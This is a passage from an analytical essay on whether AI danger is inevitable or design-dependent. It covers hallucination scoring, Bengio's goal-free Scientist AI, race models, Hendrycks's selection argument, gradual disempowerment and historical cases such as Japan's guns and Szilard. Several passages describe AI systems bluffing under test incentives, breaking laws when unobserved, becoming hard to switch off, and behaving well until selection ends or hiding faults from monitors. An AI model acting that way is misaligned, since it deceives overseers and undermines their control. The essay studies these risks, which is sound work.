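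Kalai and colleagues set a more informative limit. It applies to a *base model*, which has been through pre-training but not post-training. They compare how often the model states falsehoods with how well it can tell true statements from false ones, in a test where half the statements are true and half are false:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

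Birthdays show where the factor of 2 comes from. For any one person, 364 dates are wrong. In the test, the model counts as accepting a date if it gives that date a probability of more than 1/364. Suppose it accepts 73 of the wrong dates, or 20% of them. Together those dates have a probability of more than 73/364, or about 20%, so the model will state one of them at least that often. But only half the statements in the test are false, so accepting 20% of the false ones adds 10 percentage points to the misclassification rate. The error rate is therefore at least twice the amount added to the misclassification rate.

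The other two terms are usually small. Two answers are valid here, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model predicts text better when its probabilities match how often things occur. A base model therefore makes mistakes as a result of doing well at its training task.

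For arbitrary facts, the limit depends on how many are rare. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that if many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A model can't learn an arbitrary date that isn't in its training data.

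But a model that doesn't know a date doesn't have to invent one. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be very useful. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones. So mathematics limits how accurate and broad a model can be at once, but developers choose how much of one to give up for the other.

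Most tests encourage models to guess, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models to answer only when they are more than, say, 90% confident, and taking off nine points for a mistake. The table shows the average score from answering under each scheme. Declining to answer scores zero under both.

| Chance that the answer is right | Mistakes cost nothing | Mistakes cost nine points |
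|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as either right or wrong. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a decent answer with some false details. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident.

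Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, whose models compete on such tests, so blaming the scoring is a little convenient for them. A company can reward honest uncertainty in its own training however the public tests are scored. But a model that admits uncertainty will score worse on those tests than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the main tests instead of adding another specialised test for hallucination.

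A model's ignorance of a fact it never saw is close to a natural-law limit. Whether it bluffs is design-contingent, and the way models are scored gives developers a reason to build ones that bluff. Xu and colleagues concluded that hallucination is unavoidable largely because they assumed that a model must answer every question. Forecasts of harmful aims rest on a comparable assumption, that a highly capable system must have aims of its own.

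### A system that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, takes the danger of AI far more seriously than LeCun does, but he too looks for a solution in design. LeCun would give a system objectives and surround them with guardrails, whereas Bengio would leave the objectives out. Bengio and colleagues call their proposal Scientist AI because the system would try to understand the world, not change it.

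The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose that someone asks whether releasing a new chemical would kill the fish in a lake. The system gives one theory a 70% chance of being right, a second 20% and a third 10%. According to the first theory the fish are in no danger, according to the second they have a 1% chance of dying, and according to the third a 60% chance. The overall risk is

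0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.2%

A system that relied only on its favourite theory would have called the chemical harmless.

Bengio and colleagues see three uses for such a system. It could help scientists directly, help researchers work out how to build superintelligent AI safely, and act as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. This is more flexible than a list of forbidden actions, although people would still have to define harm and decide how much risk to accept.

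They also describe ways to stop the system from acquiring goals by accident. If it were rewarded whenever its forecasts came true, it could earn more reward by influencing events, for instance by publishing a forecast that changed the result of an election. To avoid this, its training would not depend on what happens in the world after it answers. It could also make its forecasts for an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

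Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer as it gets more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, which is to give the correct probabilities, and more computing power would bring it closer to that solution. This would be an advantage over today's systems, which they believe become less safe as they get more. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and any real system would have to approximate the solution. The proposal is a research plan, so nobody can yet tell how good the approximation would be.

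Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn even a perfectly working non-agentic system into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, tell the system what happened and ask again. A short program could automate this. The program and the model together would then observe, plan and act in pursuit of a goal, without any change to the model's training.

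Such an agent would at least pursue a goal that a person had given it, with no hidden aims from training. The goal might still be badly worded, as in Russell's example of curing cancer as quickly as possible. A careful user could have the program also request an estimate of the probability that each action would cause serious harm, and stop if the estimate was too high. But a careless or malicious user could leave out this check. Bengio and colleagues therefore want security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

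A system's aims can therefore depend on its training, the program around the model, and the person running it. An agent can do more for its user than a system that only answers questions, so even users who mean no harm would have a reason to write that short program.

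## How competition can override safer designs

A safer design protects people only if developers use it, and using it may put them at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies are about to release AI agents. One spends six months testing its agent and makes it ask a person before doing anything irreversible. The other releases its agent at once and lets it act alone. If customers prefer the faster agent, the careful company loses sales that would have paid for training its next model. It can drop its precautions, or keep them and gradually become irrelevant. This can happen even if the managers of both companies would prefer that everyone test for six months.

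The time, money or performance that a developer gives up for a safer design is its *safety cost*. Competition can make such a cost decisive, but only if every step of the process goes through:

| Step | What has to be true | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The safer design costs more | Precautions take time or money, or limit what the system can do | A safer design that works as well and costs no more |
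| A rival skips the cost | The rival expects to bear little of the harm, and no rule stops it | Liability, an enforceable agreement, or a danger that falls on the builder |
| The rival gains ground | Buyers care more about speed and price than about safety | Buyers who demand safety |
| Others follow or lose influence | The advantage is large and lasts | A small or brief advantage |

Competition discourages some safety measures much more than others. The extra line of instructions that Anthropic's researchers used to limit the side effects of cheating costs almost nothing to add, so developers have no competitive reason to leave it out. Bengio's proposed system without goals would lose its developer business, because customers want agents that get things done.

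Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a safer design costs $50 million more, and the riskier one has a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would save money by choosing the safer design. But a company worth only $2 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $20 million and the riskier design is cheaper. Liability is therefore least effective against the largest disasters, and it couldn't be enforced at all after human extinction.

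Buyers can do the same job. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that aviation became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers want to arrive alive and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, yet it has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy. (Chernobyl's designers, who chose cheaper fuel, worked for a state without commercial rivals, so competition isn't the only reason people skip a safety cost.)

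However, airline passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves, while someone who buys an AI agent bears only a tiny share of any risk it poses to the rest of humanity, just as a driver breathes only a little of their own car's exhaust. Demand from buyers is therefore likely to produce agents that don't delete their owners' files, but much less likely to produce agents that are safe for everyone else, unless regulators or courts step in.

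An agreement between rivals can also work if it includes every serious competitor and each can check on the others. A company could promise six months of testing and quietly do only three, so the agreement would probably need inspectors.

### Free to choose, for a while

*Technological determinism* is the view that no one has much control over which technologies people build or what those technologies do to society. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, who studied the subject as an academic, defends a version of it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Earlier writers such as Jacques Ellul had described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. Later scholars, called constructivists, closely studied how particular inventions came about and found only people making decisions based on their own ideas and interests, and many of them dismissed determinism.

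Dafoe thinks both groups saw something real, at different scales. He compares them to scientists studying water. Wind and thrown stones cause ripples and the moon causes tides, but a scientist who watches only ripples might scoff at a colleague who believes the moon affects the water level. Similarly, someone reading the minutes of meetings will find people choosing freely, while someone comparing civilisations over centuries will find patterns that nobody chose.

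In Dafoe's theory, competition connects the two scales. A new technology lets people do something without forcing them to, and many groups may ignore it. But if one group gains an economic or military advantage by adopting it, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

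Competition can force a choice without an actual war or bankruptcy, because governments and companies try to foresee its effects, much as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels to avoid learning from crashes. This makes the theory more plausible for peaceful times, but also harder to test. If a government adopts a weapon because it fears falling behind, the cause might be real competition or just a widespread belief in it. Dafoe acknowledges this difficulty and also concedes that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. That decline matters because his clearest case, Japan's forced opening to the West in the 1850s, involved warships.

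Under this theory, each of the two AI companies can really choose to test for six months, but an industry can't keep doing so for decades if testing is a serious handicap. The theory doesn't establish whether testing is a handicap. If careful companies attracted more customers, the same competitive pressure would make careful testing more common.

Dafoe's theory also has a level above military and economic competition, at which a society may beat its rivals and still fail because it ruins its environment. In the long run, such failures should eliminate self-destructive technologies, but only if some societies avoid the mistake and survive to replace those that made it.

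One way to act on the theory is to reduce what developers must sacrifice for safety before competitive pressure arrives. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car and had ready when cars spread. He thinks much of AI safety research follows this logic, but warns that steering technology in general is hard. Someone has to spot two workable paths that others haven't already taken, then predict which will turn out better.

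### Racing when disaster hits everyone

It might seem that nobody would cut corners on a danger that could kill them too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to show how people might. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities determine the outcome:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (the Greek letter mu). A high μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting.
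- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

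In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Imagine that every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Neither lowering nor raising s pays when the gain equals the cost:

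s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, it comes to 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams and the same values, it comes to 1, so the chance of disaster is zero.

Knowing more makes things worse. The table gives the chance of disaster for the same values of e and μ.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
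|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. If the second team considers losing as bad as a disaster, it will give up nearly all its precautions to win. A leader that is 0.3 points ahead must then lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

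More teams usually mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for instance, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

Reducing enmity helps in every version of the model. In the worked example with five teams, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 raises their safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The modellers therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They think μ is harder to change because it depends largely on the technology, though researchers might favour approaches where cutting corners gains little.

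The danger in this model is entirely design-contingent, because every team could choose complete safety, yet competition can still make disaster more likely than not. But the result depends heavily on e, which measures how bad a team considers losing the race relative to disaster. With five teams and μ = 2, all of them choose complete safety if e is at most 0.4. A company's managers might hate to lose a race, but few would consider losing even 40% as bad as human extinction.

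However, they may not believe that extinction is at stake. The model assumes that every team knows how dangerous its shortcuts are. If all five instead think shortcuts are only a tenth as dangerous as they are, then by the same calculation an enmity of just 0.05 is enough to make them abandon all precautions. Ordinary commercial rivalry might easily reach that level, so a race between companies that underrate the danger looks more worrying than one between moderately hostile companies that understand it.

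War can raise enmity even when leaders judge the danger correctly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) imagines leaders who think that giving their military AI more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, but that holding back means certain defeat. If they would win the war as long as they kept control, the gamble makes sense whenever they consider defeat more than a tenth as bad as losing control. Their enemies can reason the same way. If both sides gamble and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and neither side has gained an advantage.

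### Many builders

In the race model only the winner's precautions matter. If instead any one of many AI projects could cause a catastrophe, the risks accumulate. When each of N projects has a probability p of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each project's risk, p, is 10%, the total risk is 65% with ten projects and 90% with 22. To keep the total at 10% with ten projects, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 1%. So an avoidable danger seems to become nearly certain once enough people have the chance to cause it, even if most of them avoid it.

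This result depends heavily on the assumption that the projects' risks are independent. If every project uses the same training method, and the 10% is the chance that this method produces dangerous aims, then either all the projects are dangerous or none are, and the total risk stays at 10% however many there are. The risk could also be partly shared. In the middle column below, half of each project's 10% risk comes from a flaw common to all the projects, and the other half is independent.

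| Projects | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | Same method, same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 22 | 90% | 71% | 10% |

As Boudry and Friederich note, AI companies often borrow ideas from competitors, and some release their models for anyone to build on. But projects differ in their data, their tests and how careful their staff are, so their risks are probably only partly shared.

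Hendrycks points out that farmers plant several varieties of a crop so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. This works because the farmer only needs some of the crop to survive. Avoiding an AI catastrophe requires that no project fail, so at a given level of risk per project, variety makes a catastrophe more likely. A shared method also means that researchers who find a flaw in one project have found it in all of them.

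The calculation also ignores how projects affect one another. A first system that worked safely might help people stop a later dangerous one, or an early accident might frighten governments into closing the other projects. p may also change with N, because in the race model projects usually take fewer precautions when they have more rivals. These effects matter little for Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe a single project would be enough to cause catastrophe.

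### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition does more than discourage precautions. He criticizes earlier accounts of AI risk for relying on flaws in training, which he calls "fragile mechanisms instead of robust processes", and bases his own account on natural selection, which he considers robust. Like Szilard, he wants to reach a conclusion before anyone knows what the technology will look like. He notes that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity and worked out evolution long before they knew about DNA.

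The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions that natural selection requires: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build a variety of them, base new ones on old ones, and imitate the most successful.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it has any intentions. An AI agent that breaks the law when it expects not to get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to earn more for its owner, and other companies will want one like it. Similarly, people will switch off a system more often if it is easy to switch off than if a business can't run without it. After a while most of the systems still running will be hard to switch off,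 even if none of them was trying to survive.

Lewontin's conditions guarantee that selection happens, but they don't determine which traits it favours. If one agent in a hundred is unscrupulous, and such agents spread 10% faster than honest ones in each generation, they become the majority after 49 generations. If fines and lost customers make them spread 10% slower instead, only about one agent in 17,000 is unscrupulous after the same 49 generations. As with k in a chain reaction, the outcome depends on whether the growth factor, here measured relative to honest agents, is above or below 1, and courts, customers and developers can all change it.

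Hendrycks thinks competition works against safer designs, and his best evidence is the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then gave up this safety property for better performance when they moved to neural networks, which nobody fully understands. This supports the claim that competition erodes safety, but it doesn't show that developers have been selecting for selfish AIs.

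### Dogs, cats and potatoes

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development looks more like dog breeding than like life in the wild. Dogs also satisfy Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, inherit traits, and differ in how many puppies they have. But people decide which dogs breed, and they have often killed the ones that attacked humans, so many breeds are gentle and obedient. Evolution tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody controls the selection, but under selective breeding the result depends on what the breeder wants. GPT-5 came about in a similar way, because people at OpenAI decided what to build after GPT-4.

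They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Breeders have made some dogs vicious on purpose, and an army might do the same with AI.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that people who choose an AI system in a competitive market mostly choose what helps them compete, so it makes little difference whether anyone calls this artificial or natural selection. If one company breeds only harmless systems, others can outcompete it by building more ruthless ones.

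Hendrycks is right that a person can make the final choice and still have few real options. But once human choices count as natural selection, selfishness in wild animals is no longer much evidence about AI, so someone has to look at what the market rewards. The two sides are closer on that question than they seem. Hendrycks himself wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where American deaths fell by 95% in twenty years. He adds that aviation's rules came after fatal accidents and that AI's rules should come before any occur.

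Boudry and Friederich give two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than planes or reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI could do harm in countless ways. AI systems are also opaque to the people who build them. Breeders, though, worked for thousands of years without understanding heredity and usually got roughly the animals and plants they wanted, along with some nasty surprises, including poisonous potatoes.

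Unlike a potato, an advanced AI system might know that it is being bred, and it could behave well until the selection was over. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's claim to have found a sturdier basis for concern than flaws in training, because the flaw would have to exist before the deception. But selecting against the faults people can see may favour systems that hide them, even without a selfish motive. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning had this effect, and nothing suggests that the model had been planning to deceive anyone beforehand.

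Both sides agree that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they began copying themselves and competing for computing power with nobody in charge, like cats that have gone feral. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still calls this mechanism a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and considers it better supported than instrumental convergence. Boudry and Friederich suggest that even then, highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving the matter to blind selection. The outcome would then depend on those systems' goals, which might not be safer.

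### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition might cause people to lose control of their future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so most goods are made by people for people. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs human police.

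Now suppose AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that doesn't, so managers hand over more and more decisions. As wages shrink, people lose influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies enriched by AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but no longer decide much, and a worse one, in which they can't afford land, energy or eventually food.

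This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and every manager's decision is sensible. Safety requires keeping people involved, which is a competitive disadvantage that better training can't remove. If anything, a more reliable and obedient AI makes it more tempting to replace people. The danger still depends on design, but mostly on how taxes, ownership and voting are designed.

The most doubtful step is the claim that people who lose their economic usefulness will also lose their influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are prosperous and politicians court them. Citizens who no longer worked could vote to tax AI companies and share the money. But pensioners' votes count because human officials, judges and soldiers uphold the law, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over those jobs too. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing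 this. Liability would do little to prevent the harm, since no single company's decision causes it, and an agreement to keep people in charge would have to cover most of the economy.

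## Has competition decided which technologies get built?

If competition forces technologies on people, we should find few societies in history that turned down a technology that would have made them richer or stronger. The number depends partly on what counts as turning a technology down. A society can *forgo* a technology by never building it or by giving it up for good. It can also *delay* it, sometimes for centuries, or build a *safer version* that does the same job.

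Delaying a natural-law danger changes little except the date. An atomic bomb of the same design would have been as destructive in 1965 as it was in 1945. But delay can remove a design-contingent danger by changing which design comes first. Suppose a risky AI system would take five years to develop, and a safe one that performs equally well would take eight. Without any delay, developers will finish the risky one first. If the risky one is delayed by four years, they will finish the safe one first, and nobody will have had to forgo AI.

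### A stream flowing into a valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that physics and economic incentives leave people almost no choice about which technologies get built. They write for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and compare this process to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

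Part of their evidence is that separate inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that factories still use to make aluminium. Whole civilisations also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies.

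People do seem to have rejected some technologies, and Barnett and colleagues try to explain these cases. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydropower also produce electricity. A fairer test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but it would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

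Given these explanations, the claim is narrower than the image of the stream suggests. Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but not that people can forgo it.

They think AI that replaces workers is in this category. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect such systems to outcompete, in nearly every job, tools that only help people.

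The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Mechanize sells automation, so it benefits if engineers with doubts decide that someone else would do the work anyway. That is a reason to check the essay's examples, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor can hold back an idea for long once the groundwork exists. Szilard's chain reaction fits this pattern, since Landau thought of it a year later. But we can learn little from simultaneous inventions about how widely people will use an invention or which version they will choose. For example, the same physics allowed both the Chernobyl reactor and a reactor that shuts itself down when it overheats.

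Nuclear weapons are also a less clear example than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Eighty years after Hiroshima, nine countries have them, though many more could have built them. Sweden and South Korea began programmes and stopped. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Some countries that went without had an ally's bombs to protect them, so they didn't give up the whole advantage. But countries can arrange alliances, and these relieved much of the pressure to build.

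### Wheels and solar panels

The best-known reply is *Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones and that incentives matter, but denies that these leave only one path. He also objects to using inevitability as an excuse for speeding up something harmful.

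Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations shared. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

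Mesoamerica's lack of carts before the Spanish conquest is a good objection to the claim that everyone develops the same things in the same order. It is weaker evidence that people can steer technology, because nobody knows whether anyone there considered carts and decided against them. Carts also came into use there after the conquest, which is roughly what someone who thinks competition decides which technologies get built would expect.

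Drago's example of renewable energy is stronger. For a long time nothing could compete with coal and oil on price, but governments subsidised solar and wind power anyway, and engineers improved them until they could compete. Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a substitute as a fact that determines whether people can restrict a technology, but renewable energy shows that people can create one on purpose. This is the strategy behind Dafoe's seat belt example.

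However, the effort took decades, and the world still burns a great deal of coal. The damage from fossil fuels built up slowly enough to leave time for a substitute, and Drago accepts that AI may leave less time. Workers will pay for tools that keep them competitive, so there is a market for AI that assists people. But that market will shrink if workers lose their wages to automation first.

Drago also argues that no evidence could count against the inevitability thesis. If people decline a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that it offered no decisive advantage. If people adopt it after three centuries, defenders can say the delay doesn't matter. This criticism seems fair when applied to the stream image, but the narrower claim can be tested, though only if someone estimates a technology's advantage beforehand and sets a deadline. Barnett and colleagues say one generation is too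 short a test for cloning, but they don't say how many would be enough.

Drago also argues, less convincingly, that people who believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit, and compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who considered revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. But Barnett and colleagues admit that people can affect the timing, and a company can profit from arriving early. Still, if recruiting a few more engineers can hasten automation, engineers who refuse can slow it. Drago says the people who can advance the best AI systems are so scarce that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and the researcher said no.

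### Japan's guns

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and guns helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. By the end of the century Japan may have had as many guns as any country in Europe.

Then the country largely lost interest. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, brought gunsmiths under government control, required permission for new orders and placed few orders themselves. Production shrank, and for more than two centuries Japanese guns hardly improved. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) as proof that a society can turn back from a weapon. Later historians have objected that guns never disappeared. Regional lords kept stocks of them, and farmers fired them to protect crops from wild boar. Japan mainly gave up developing better guns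 and using guns in war.

The shoguns could restrict guns because they had defeated their rivals. Japan was at peace, and few foreign enemies could reach it. One government controlled nearly everyone who could make a gun, so lords who obeyed the rules did not have to fear that a neighbour was secretly arming. The restrictions also suited the government, which did not want its subjects well armed.

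In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed four American warships into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger fleet the next year, and the Japanese government signed a treaty. The government and its domestic opponents were soon buying modern rifles and cannon, and in 1868 the opponents overthrew the government.

This history fits Dafoe's theory well. Japan neglected its guns while it had no military competition, and began to catch up as soon as competition returned. But the retreat lasted about 250 years, which is a long time to dismiss as mere delay. People who hope to hold back a dangerous kind of AI for even thirty years could take some encouragement from it, except that no government today controls AI developers everywhere the way the shoguns controlled Japanese gunsmiths.

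### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard tried to hold back nuclear weapons without any government's help. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Nobody took much notice until fission was discovered, when he tried again. Weart reconstructed what happened from letters, cables and interviews.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris. He warned that fission might release neutrons, that these might make a bomb possible, and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was studying fission and asking for help for a refugee, but he didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed with no cable, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published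 their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Teller then pressed Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority, and the journal held the papers back.

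On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, to prove who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Blackett, who had once told Szilard that nobody in England would fund his fantastic ideas, supported the plan, and so did Cockcroft. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but joined in. A rival laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* helped.

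The French called the plan "very reasonable" but too late. They had read an American news release that wrongly credited the Washington laboratory with finding the important neutrons first, so they thought the secret was already out. When Szilard explained the mistake, Joliot replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

The French physicists later recalled several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. They doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, and if someone else published first, they would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought copies of secret papers would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and they knew the plan only as the idea of two refugees with no great standing at Columbia. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, refugees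 led the campaign because American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed to be done.

On 22 April Joliot's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. The British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the war office. According to MIRI's summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, Joliot's publication caused several major powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

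Competition for scientific credit and research money, rather than for military power, defeated the plan, because a single refusal could ruin it. But the plan could have succeeded. Weart thinks it came very close, and that the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. He withheld one of his own papers on reactors, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that pointed the way to plutonium, the other material for atomic bombs. When Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite suitable for reactors, Szilard wanted to keep that secret too. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague asked him not to publish the result. That June, two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery that was an essential step towards plutonium. After protests from as far away as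 Britain, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that soon controlled all American publication on fission, without help from the government.

Weart believes the secrecy about carbon may have mattered a great deal. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. However, Ord notes that Soviet physicists published the correct finding about graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and apparently nobody in Germany noticed. Secrecy could also give things away. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists vanished from the journals.

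Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, although this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Szilard also helped start the competition he feared when he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn him that a bomb might be possible. Fear of a German bomb was a main motive for both the American and British programmes, which suggests that believing there is a race can drive development much as a real race would.

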